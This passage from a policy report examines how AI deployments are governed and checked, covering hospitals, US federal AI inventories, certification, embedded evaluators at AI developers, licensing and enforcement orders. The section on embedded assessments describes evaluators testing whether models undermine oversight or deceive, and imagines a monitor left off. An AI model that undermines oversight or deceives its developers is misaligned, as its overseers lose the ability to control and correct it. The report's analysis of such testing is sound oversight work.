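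*Paying for clinical AI* describes a health system where ten people handled set-up, training and troubleshooting for an AI scribe available to more than 2,400 clinicians. That is about one person per 240 clinicians, but a clinic with 24 clinicians cannot reduce its support staff in proportion. A hospital that runs AI on its own machines pays for more of the staff and equipment directly. In one case, salaries exceeded $100,000 a year and the servers cost more than $200,000.

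Responding to alerts also takes staff time. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* assumes that one alert system for cancer patients, which no hospital had yet deployed, would take up a quarter of a nurse's post, or ten hours a week. At five to ten minutes an alert, the nurse could respond to 60 to 120 alerts in that time, but would have no time left for the patient education that the role also includes.

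Deployers seldom budget for withdrawal. Wang and Wang describe a government hospital in Southeast Asia that closed its staff chatbot after 14 months because few people used it and it duplicated other systems. The hospital had the authority to close the chatbot and an alternative to use in its place, but nobody recorded what closing it cost.

### The case for minimum viable governance

When review is expensive, an organisation can pay for more of it or reduce how much it needs. Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet argue for reducing the need in *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, published in March 2026 by the Center for Information Systems Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They argue that a central committee cannot review every proposed use of AI quickly enough, and recommend the least governance that still manages risk effectively and leaves room to pursue opportunities.

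Their main example is a global financial firm they call FinCo. It spent nearly a year writing an AI policy with hundreds of participants. Regional committees reviewed low- and medium-risk proposals monthly, and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk ones quarterly. One low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data waited six months for approval. Staff needed approval from lawyers and a committee even to use the firm's own secure chatbot, so many went back to unapproved, unsupervised tools.

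Such a delay can arise when a committee receives proposals faster than it can decide them. A committee that receives 30 a month and can decide 20 has 120 waiting after a year, which is six months' work. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest sending fewer proposals to the committee. At another organisation they studied, high-risk projects got a full review, medium-risk ones used platforms with built-in controls, and low-risk ones went ahead with approved tools. Staff later revisited projects to see whether the risk had grown. At a third, a healthcare provider, software logged every exchange with the AI and screened the outputs for false statements and policy violations.

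The proposal rests on interviews with 17 leaders at FinCo in 2025 and on the centre's earlier research. Member companies fund the centre, and many of them would welcome lighter governance. The briefing's most impressive figures come from earlier work on simpler company policies, published in January 2023, when generative AI was barely in use. In that work, teams halved the time they needed for complex decisions and found new opportunities at three times the usual rate. The briefing gives no results from FinCo's redesigned system and does not compare harm under the two approaches.

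FinCo is therefore good evidence that slow approval can lead staff to use AI without the firm's knowledge, but weak evidence that the proposed replacement is safe. It also shows how surveys can miss such use, because FinCo had a policy, committees and a secure platform, and could have met every item on a governance questionnaire while its staff used tools the firm had never approved.

Built-in controls suit some risks better than others. Software can block a forbidden data transfer or mask a customer's name without a committee. A control that recognises a wrongful refusal of credit is much harder to program, and a log of every refusal helps only if somebody reads it. Van der Meulen and colleagues say that rising incidents or gaps in the audit trail show that governance is too light. A rise in incidents is a late sign, and a firm that rarely looks for errors may miss it. A deployer that approves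 projects faster should therefore spend some of the saved time checking outputs.

### Whether small deployers should go without

Lu and colleagues want those responsible for AI models to require audits like theirs before deployment. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of clinical applications, similarly recommends that health systems assess whether they have the local skills for validation, monitoring and periodic review. Taken strictly and combined with Dietterich's argument, this recommendation means that a hospital without those skills should not deploy a clinical AI tool.

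Gulamali and colleagues object that if regulators require local validation before poorer hospitals get help doing it, those hospitals will go without AI. They want governments to build capacity first and enforce complex duties later. They have a point about going without AI, since a tool that is worse than a specialist may still help patients in a town that has no specialist.

But somebody has to notice when the tool is wrong, and that town has no specialist to do so. The places that would benefit most from good advice may therefore be the least able to notice the tool's mistakes. The tool that a strict rule denies them also may not be useful. In McDill's article, Nong warns that poorly resourced hospitals buy products designed for patients who may be very different from their own. Without local evidence, neither side knows whether a particular hospital's patients would gain or lose.

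The dispute is easier to resolve if the minimum specifies what must be done, not who employs the people doing it. A hospital can do without its own data scientist if someone else reliably analyses its results, but it needs a person on site who can stop the tool, a way to carry on without it and a route for complaints, all of which cost relatively little. Staff can also raise some governance questions without any data science. The American Hospital Association's *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* (2026), a sponsored article, reports that before North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital, introduced an AI scribe, its doctors asked whether patients should consent to its use.

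### Shared services, provider monitoring and narrower uses

Gulamali and colleagues propose a network in which experienced hospitals, universities, law firms and technology companies act as hubs that help smaller organisations choose, test and monitor AI. Sharing this work could save a lot of time. Suppose 75 of Stanford's 115 hours went into designing the audit and writing code, and 40 into local data. Ten hospitals working alone would need 1,150 hours, but only 475 if they shared the design and code.

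The survey figures offer some support for sharing staff, since belonging to a hospital system is one way to do so and system hospitals report far more testing. These hospitals may also be richer, so sharing probably explains only part of the gap. Gulamali and colleagues also point to the federal centres that helped medical practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted at least part of an electronic records system, compared with 58% of other practices. However, practices that were keener to adopt electronic records may have been more likely to join, and installing a records system is a different task from noticing that a model has drifted.

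The direct test is still a small pilot, which began in 2024 and supports four of the United States' roughly 1,500 community health centres and one of its roughly 6,200 hospitals. It had no results when Gulamali and colleagues wrote in October 2025. Some of them work for organisations that could become paid hubs, including Epic and a law firm, so the promised independent evaluation will be important.

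Hubs can lack capacity too. A staff member of Iowa's primary care association told CHAI, a coalition that publishes guidance on health AI, that local health centres did not know where to start and that the association could not keep up with every development either. Small hospitals must still do some of the work themselves. Gulamali and colleagues recommend a team with five kinds of expertise at each site, which is a lot for a hospital with 20 beds, though outsiders can fill some of the roles. Pooled results can also hide a fault at one site, as the earlier sepsis example showed.

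Providers are well placed to monitor models because they can see many customers at once and repair the models. Good software from a provider may also make local testing easier. In 2024, 80% of model users with health records software from the leading supplier tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of those with other suppliers, although the first group may have tested more because it had more money.

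The provider also has a commercial interest in good results, and Epic's published figures for its first sepsis model were better than those Michigan measured. A small hospital should therefore ask for results on its own patients and the right to share them with an independent reviewer. The hospital also has to supply the outcome data.

Narrowing the use is the only one of these options a hospital can adopt without outside help. It reduces the number of people a fault can affect and the hours spent on review. But it barely reduces the fixed work of an audit, and it slows the detection of faults. If a hospital with ten sepsis cases a month ran its alert only on wards that saw five of them, it would need about 18 months instead of nine to notice the fall in sensitivity described earlier.

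A small deployer gains more by choosing tasks where staff can see errors immediately and correct them before they do harm. AI scribing may qualify if the doctor reads each draft while the conversation is still fresh, though this takes time. Wang and Wang cite a study of 200 consultations at UCI Health in California, where clinicians made 1,804 word-level edits to AI drafts, or about nine per consultation. The study did not measure how long the edits took, so a clinic would have to time its own doctors before deciding whether they have enough time to use the tool.

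## What US federal agencies' records show about meeting a minimum

US federal agencies' records are a rare public test of a minimum that comes with a duty to stop using AI if it is not met. Like the hospitals in the surveys, the agencies describe their own work, but they do so publicly, one AI use at a time, against a fixed list of required practices. By 3 April 2026, an agency had to document M-25-21's minimum practices for each high-impact use of AI or stop that use.

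### Blank answers in the 2025 inventory

Each year agencies list their uses of AI, and OMB combines the lists into one inventory. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, and that agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of the high-impact uses. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' earlier inventories.

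AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register built from OMB's file, counts agencies' answers about each practice for the 445 high-impact uses.

| Practice | Established | In progress | No answer | Highest possible share of deployed uses with the practice established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 318 | 20% |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 317 | 16% |
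| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 318 | 16% |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 318 | 18% |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 318 | 20% |
| Appeal process (not applicable to 34) | 16 | 78 | 317 | 7% |

AI Analytics stresses that about seven in ten answers are missing. But roughly two-thirds of those blanks break no rule, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires answers to these questions only for fully deployed high-impact uses. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, linked the entries from three years of inventories, and their percentages imply that 227 of the 445 uses were deployed. The table's last column divides the number of established practices by 227, which assumes that every answer came from a deployed use. For operator training, Das and colleagues give the actual share, which was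 18%.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) similarly found that over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information. That figure is harsh because it counts "in process" as lacking, and agencies had to publish their inventories by 28 January but had until April to finish the practices.

Das and colleagues found that agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses, 94 of them at VA. If VA had no other deployed high-impact uses, as its later update suggests, the remaining agencies left the question blank for only 8 of their 133.

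OMB last updated its combined file on 14 April, but agencies kept revising their own inventories. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, first published its list in February and reissued it in April and May, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*. Evidence about the deadline must therefore come mainly from the agencies' own revisions.

### What agencies did at the deadline

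The news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline and compared their replies with their inventories. The table gives the main results from FedScoop's article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Its reply | Its inventory in April |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | It had met every requirement and had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
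| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Answers for all 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Monitoring still in progress and independent review unfinished |
| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact use retired; no established appeal process listed for the other two |
| EPA | It was still confirming the status of its uses | One use relabelled as not high-impact; the only deployed high-impact use still short of the requirements |
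| Energy | None | Both deployed high-impact uses relabelled as not high-impact |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | None | No update |

VA's 90 completed uses and four withdrawn ones add up to the 94 that had blank answers in OMB's file. Someone who read only that file would have thought VA had nothing to report. The completed answers don't show whether VA did the work that spring or had done it earlier without writing it down. Stanford's audit took 115 person-hours for two models. At that rate, 90 would take 5,175 hours, or about three years for one person. A department as large as VA could have done that in the year it had, but it could also have filled in the form after much less thorough checks.

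The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had more sensitive systems and was slower to meet the minimum. One was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the app had been in use since May 2025, but as of January, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring arrangements and had no established fail-safe or appeal process. In April, after the deadline, FedScoop still listed the app as deployed.

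DHS published its update in July, more than three months late, and generally filled in the missing answers. A partial government shutdown may explain some of the delay, but DHS had had a year's notice. OMB's previous memo had also imposed a similar duty, telling agencies to stop using non-compliant systems from December 2024 (Just Security, 2025). The public record does not show which safeguards were working between April and July.

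FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the same update withdrew several systems. ICE retired a tool that screened job applicants' résumés and Hurricane Score, which rated how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. ICE also moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted its answers about safeguards. ICE gave no reason for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether it had limited the reader's use enough to qualify for the pilot exemption.

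### Leaving the high-impact category

An agency can also end its duties for a use by deciding that the use is not high-impact. Das and colleagues traced 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. In 2025, agencies classed 228 of them as high-impact. They labelled 16 of the other 44 "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", for which OMB required a written explanation. They labelled the remaining 28 "not high-impact", which required no published explanation, and gave none for 18 of them.

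The required explanations often contain little about the particular system. Agencies gave explanations for 109 uses across the whole inventory, but wrote only 69 different texts. The Justice Department gave the same sentence for all 32 of its uses, saying only that the output was not a principal basis for a significant decision.

Some relabelling was probably right. In April, the Energy Department relabelled two uses, both general Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and such tools are seldom used to decide anything about a person's rights. DHS also raised one airport screening tool to high-impact in July. But in the same update, Customs and Border Protection lowered the classification of an app that checks travellers' identities, gave no reason and erased its earlier answers about safeguards.

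Officials also apply the definition inconsistently. Brookings found that ICE tended to exclude a system if its output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection classed similar systems as high-impact. Two offices in the Justice Department disagreed about what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has helped determine who is eligible for early release.

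In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, suggests a simpler test, in which an official asks whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That would be much easier to answer, but it would also bring in many minor tools, which would take up reviewers' time.

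An agency with little capacity to govern AI can appear to have no uses that need governing. The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no high-impact uses, but in September 2026 its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them and that its inventory omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), managers said the pilot was not high-impact even though it might flag loans as fraudulent, and the inspector general disagreed. The SBA had published its first inventory only in March 2026. It blamed poor documentation and staff turnover for not publishing one in 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026).

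Agencies may stop treating whole categories of AI use as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). ICE had classified its résumé-screening tool as high-impact before retiring the tool. An agency that followed the new advice could deploy a similar tool without the minimum practices.

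Waivers have been rare. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found that in autumn 2025, 17 of 20 published compliance plans described a process for granting waivers, but none disclosed an approved one. In April, FedScoop identified one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had waived the tool's independent review, although it didn't need a waiver because it had classed the tool as not high-impact.

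Relabelling a system takes much less work than getting a waiver, so the small number of waivers may not mean that agencies found the practices manageable. A waiver needs a written risk assessment and yearly renewal, whereas an agency that moves a use to "not high-impact" can change one field in the inventory and stop reporting on safeguards. Das and colleagues recommend that agencies explain every such move, giving the evidence and naming the office responsible. That would remove much of the advantage of relabelling.

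### Governance theater or poor reporting

In *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment*, dos Santos and Mosconi (2026) analysed an earlier inventory of 1,757 AI uses and found that agencies reported internal approval for most of them but substantive safeguards for only a small fraction. They call this "governance theater". But agencies may have had more safeguards than they recorded, or may not have been asked to record them.

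The reporting form accounts for some of the gap. In 2024, agencies had to answer the detailed governance questions only for uses that might affect rights or safety, about one in six of the total. A count across all uses would therefore find few safeguards, however careful the agencies were. Dos Santos and Mosconi report that sorting uses by risk does not close the gap, which partly answers the objection that the form produces it.

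Das and colleagues provide better evidence of poor reporting. They compared agencies' answers to four required questions about the same uses in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and VA accounted for 84% of those that had disappeared. The two departments are much more likely to have changed how they filled in the form than to have changed hundreds of systems. For example, VA's 2024 entry for its Care Assessment Needs score, the algorithm whose precision fell during the pandemic, listed race, sex, age and socioeconomic status among its inputs, but the 2025 entry left the question blank.

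Some answers are complete but have no substance, which poor reporting does not explain. For many uses, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards by stating that the person responsible had "relied on DOJ AI governance practices". DHS was already using its résumé-screening tool when it wrote that a later impact assessment would identify the potential impacts. "Theater" seems a fair description of these entries, though not of the answers VA left blank. The word also suggests an intention to impress, which the records can't establish. An understaffed office might paste one sentence into 32 entries to finish the form.

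Dos Santos and Mosconi also found that internal approval was associated with more deployment, and substantive safeguards with less. Safeguards may slow deployment, or agencies may apply them mostly to difficult systems that would have taken longer anyway.

Some weak governance reportedly stems from vendors' systems, which agencies can neither fully inspect nor control. This could affect much of the government, since Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed AI uses for which agencies gave details. An agency has the most power to demand access before it signs the contract. GAO has recommended that VA systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and lists the recommendation as still open.

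### What the duty to stop changed

The deadline's clearest effect was on disclosure. VA had left the safeguard questions blank in the winter but answered them for 90 uses by mid-April, very likely at least partly because of the deadline. Its effect on the systems is harder to establish. Labor and NASA said they had withdrawn uses that did not meet the requirements, but ICE did not explain why it retired Hurricane Score. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended.

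The rule also left agencies ways to meet the deadline without protecting anyone. If an agency relabels a system or returns it to pilot status, the same people may still receive the same output. A stop rule therefore works only if someone outside the office using the system checks such changes. An agency that stayed silent, as DHS did until July, could apparently keep its systems running.

Setting a deadline also doesn't give agencies the reviewers they need. Brookings counted 318 federal job advertisements that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time posts requiring them between the start of 2025 and March 2026. Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that cuts to staff and contracts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would instead give AI agents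 minimal privileges and monitor the network continuously. That may be enough for routine IT work, but M-25-21 requires human oversight for high-impact uses, and network monitoring would not reveal that a benefits decision was wrong.

The inventory gives little warning of such shortages. In 2024, OMB asked agencies whether each system could act without direct human involvement and whether its documentation was complete. Agencies reported complete documentation for only 17% of all uses that year. OMB dropped both questions from the 2025 questionnaire. It asked whether operators had been trained, but not how many there were or how long they had for each case.

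It also contains no measure of harm. An agency must state whether it tested a system, but not how often the system was wrong, so a system that did badly in its test could still count as tested. Agencies are also not asked how many people a system affects, what share of its errors reviewers catch or whether anyone has been hurt. DHS used Hurricane Score for about seven years before retiring it. In its 2025 entry, DHS acknowledged that an inaccurate score could lead to supervision that was too strict or too lenient, but it gave no error rate and said the law did not allow an appeal. Without those figures, nobody outside the department can tell whether retiring the tool made officers' decisions better or worse.

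## How the conditions are certified, inspected and enforced

An outside checker can ask for the error rates that US federal agencies leave out of their inventories. How much outside checking achieves depends on what evidence the checker can see and what an organisation loses by failing to meet the conditions. The table lists the main methods of checking, roughly from the smallest loss to the largest.

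| Method | Who checks | Evidence | When | If the organisation falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission certificate for US hospitals | A private accreditor | Policies, lists of tools, monitoring, training | When a hospital applies | It gets no certificate but may keep using AI |
| Certificate under the standard ISO/IEC 42001 | A commercial auditor | Procedures, records, interviews | Yearly, with a full audit every third year | It corrects the fault or loses the certificate |
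| Embedded assessment of AI developers | Outsiders whom the developer invites | Internal models, records and staff, within limits | For an agreed period | The assessors publish their criticism |
| Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in Britain | The government | The company's repute, finances and capability; the vehicle's safety | Before use and throughout it | It may face a fine or lose its authorisation |
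| Order after harm | A regulator or attorney general | Whatever investigators can demand | After a suspected violation, then for years | It may lose the right to use the technology |

### Voluntary certification

The Joint Commission, a non-profit body that accredits hospitals, launched a certificate for the responsible use of AI in June 2026. The Joint Commission (2025) had announced the plan a year earlier with CHAI, a coalition that publishes guidance on health AI. The standards cover five areas, according to the trade magazine 24x7: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Assessors may look for written policies on which uses of AI a hospital permits and prohibits, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). A Joint Commission executive told Healthcare Dive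 that hospitals also need a register of their AI products and a way to track changes to them.

The certificate covers the organisation but not its tools. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the programme does not certify appropriate uses either. Certification is therefore evidence of the organisation's general maturity. A certified hospital could presumably still run a sepsis alert at a threshold that suits another hospital's patients.

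The Joint Commission deliberately left many decisions to the hospitals. It considered prescribing who should take part in governance, but dropped the idea because the chief operating officer of a tiny hospital may also fix the boiler and draw blood. That seems sensible, since what matters is that somebody does the work. But each hospital also decides which tools need governance. The Joint Commission's chief digital officer told Healthcare Dive that a laundry's washing machine doesn't need it and a CT scanner probably does. A program that ranks patients for follow-up calls is harder to classify, and an understaffed hospital has a reason to leave it out.

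Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced in July that it was the first network to earn the certificate. Its announcement lists what the assessors examined but gives no results for any tool. Hospitals in large systems were already far more likely than independent ones to test their models, so a voluntary certificate may mostly go to hospitals that need it least. The standards would matter more if the Joint Commission moved them into its ordinary accreditation, which many hospitals use to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

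Any organisation that builds or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It describes a *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation assesses the risks of its AI, checks its own work and corrects any problems. The organisation pays a commercial auditor to carry out a full audit and return every year after that.

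Yearly visits are better than a single inspection, but the organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, and the standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum catch rate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned this certificate. The first of the misconfigured security tests in which its models entered real companies' systems took place a year later. The certificate may not have covered tests that another company built. Even if it did, an auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic had a procedure for managing suppliers without discovering that one test was connected to the internet.

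### Outside review of frontier developers

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that an independent reviewer check whether an AI company follows its own published safety framework. They accept that such reviews could expose secrets, cost money and damage reputations, and they offer versions from minimal to comprehensive. If a company fully followed a weak framework, the reviewer would still have to report compliance, so the proposal works best where somebody else has judged the framework itself.

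In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. It observes that outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, whereas some of the worst failures could come earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. It adds that many risks depend as much on the developer's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo sells its expertise in this kind of work, but its last point is hard to dispute, since testing a model is not a way to examine its developer's procedures.

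Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work with company equipment and that Anthropic can require certain redactions. Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

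METR's first large study at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. The work took roughly 1,100 hours, nearly ten times as many as Stanford spent auditing two hospital models.

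The access let METR disagree with Anthropic on a point that outsiders could hardly have judged. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

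A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) declined for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that scrutinises AI. He seems right in principle, since bank examiners have long read commercial secrets without publishing them. But examiners have legal duties of confidence and secure systems, so a specialised regulator might be a safer recipient than a parliamentary committee.

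### The narrower pilots at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: Apollo, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The table gives each assessor's task and an important limit, based on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

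| Assessor | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models try to undermine oversight and whether OpenAI would notice (six people, four months) | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| Goodfire | Examine models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers only that run in the first phase |
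| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour (six weeks) | May not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

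Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Under the rule on conversations, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found the evidence itself, for instance in the logs. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Nightingale's researchers think the limits could leave Apollo without a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

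Transluce's limit applies to systems that a developer uses only in-house, which the fewest laws cover. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a safeguard because in 2024 OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay releases, but the public will have to trust the committee to act.

Independent evaluation also has no settled system of funding, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though the companies supply computing power. The consultancy Accenture will also evaluate Anthropic's models, and Anthropic says both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. Accenture makes part of its money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has more to lose than a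 non-profit by offending a leading developer. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

### Licensing before use

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before it may drive itself on public roads. One company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and that company must be of good repute, have good financial standing and be capable of meeting its obligations competently. Where nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must meet similar conditions.

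The tests of repute, finances and capability are minimum organisational conditions written into a statute. A company that had hidden faults from an earlier regulator might fail the repute test. Its finances matter because a company close to bankruptcy might dismiss its safety staff. The capability test would have been the most useful in Uber's case. An inspector who asked who watched the recordings of Uber's test operators would have learned, before anyone died, that managers rarely watched them.

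The conditions still apply after a company is authorised. The government can order the company to correct a failing, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. It can also be a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. Operators may speak more openly to these inspectors than to the police.

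Nobody yet knows how strict the capability test will be, because the Act leaves much of the detail to regulations. In 2025 the government was aiming to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. The financial test will probably favour large companies, whatever their safety record.

Licensing suits self-driving vehicles partly because a few companies will run many similar ones. Hospitals are a harder case. Repeating Stanford's 115-hour audit every year at each of the roughly 6,200 US hospitals would require about 400 full-time staff and cover only two models per hospital. A regulator could reduce the work by licensing only the uses with the most serious consequences.

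### Orders after harm

From 2012 to 2020 the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects US consumers, alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had used poor-quality images and had no procedure for tracking false matches. According to the complaint, false alerts led employees to follow customers, search them or accuse them in front of others. One of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to settle.

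The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also set conditions for any automated biometric surveillance the chain might use later. Rite Aid would have to:

- put a qualified employee in charge of a written monitoring programme;
- assess the risks before deployment and at least once a year afterwards;
- train the staff who act on alerts;
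- tell customers about the system and respond to their complaints;
- stop using the system if it could not control the risk of harm from inaccurate results.

The Rite Aid order is close to a complete minimum for a single use, with a yearly interval like the one OMB removed from its rules for federal agencies. But it came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system, and it could do little for a customer whom staff had wrongly searched in 2015. The chain closed its last stores in October 2025, with more than half of the ban still to run, so nobody will learn whether the conditions would have worked.

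State officials can impose similar duties. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its automated lending models for discrimination. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement requires Earnest to maintain written policies and internal controls for its models, test them for unfair results and report to her office. Unlike Rite Aid, Earnest could keep using automated models, so its settlement may provide better evidence of whether imposed governance works.

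An order binds only the company it names, although other companies' lawyers read it as a guide to what regulators expect. Whether an order stays in force can also depend on who runs the regulator. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the order unduly burdened innovation.

### The enforcer's own capacity

New York City has required employers since July 2023 to commission a yearly independent bias audit of any automated tool they use to screen candidates for jobs in the city. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation and can be higher for later ones, according to Langley (2026) in *NYC Local Law 144*.

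DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged this enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 that the department had missed. If the auditors were right about all of them, the department caught about 6% of the breaches, a far lower rate than reviewers achieved in most of the experiments on AI errors.

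The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, partly because calls to the city's 311 helpline often failed to reach it. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools, three-quarters never got through to the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors also found incomplete documentation and little proactive enforcement, and that the department agreed to adopt most of their recommendations.

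Better call handling would have a limited effect, because rejected applicants seldom know that a program was involved. Inspectors also can't identify violations just by looking for missing audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13, but the others had not necessarily broken the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Federal agencies also decide for themselves whether a use is high-impact, but they have to list the use even if they decide it is not.

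The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness. Another audit by the Comptroller found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesman answered that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully or that they are using more AI.

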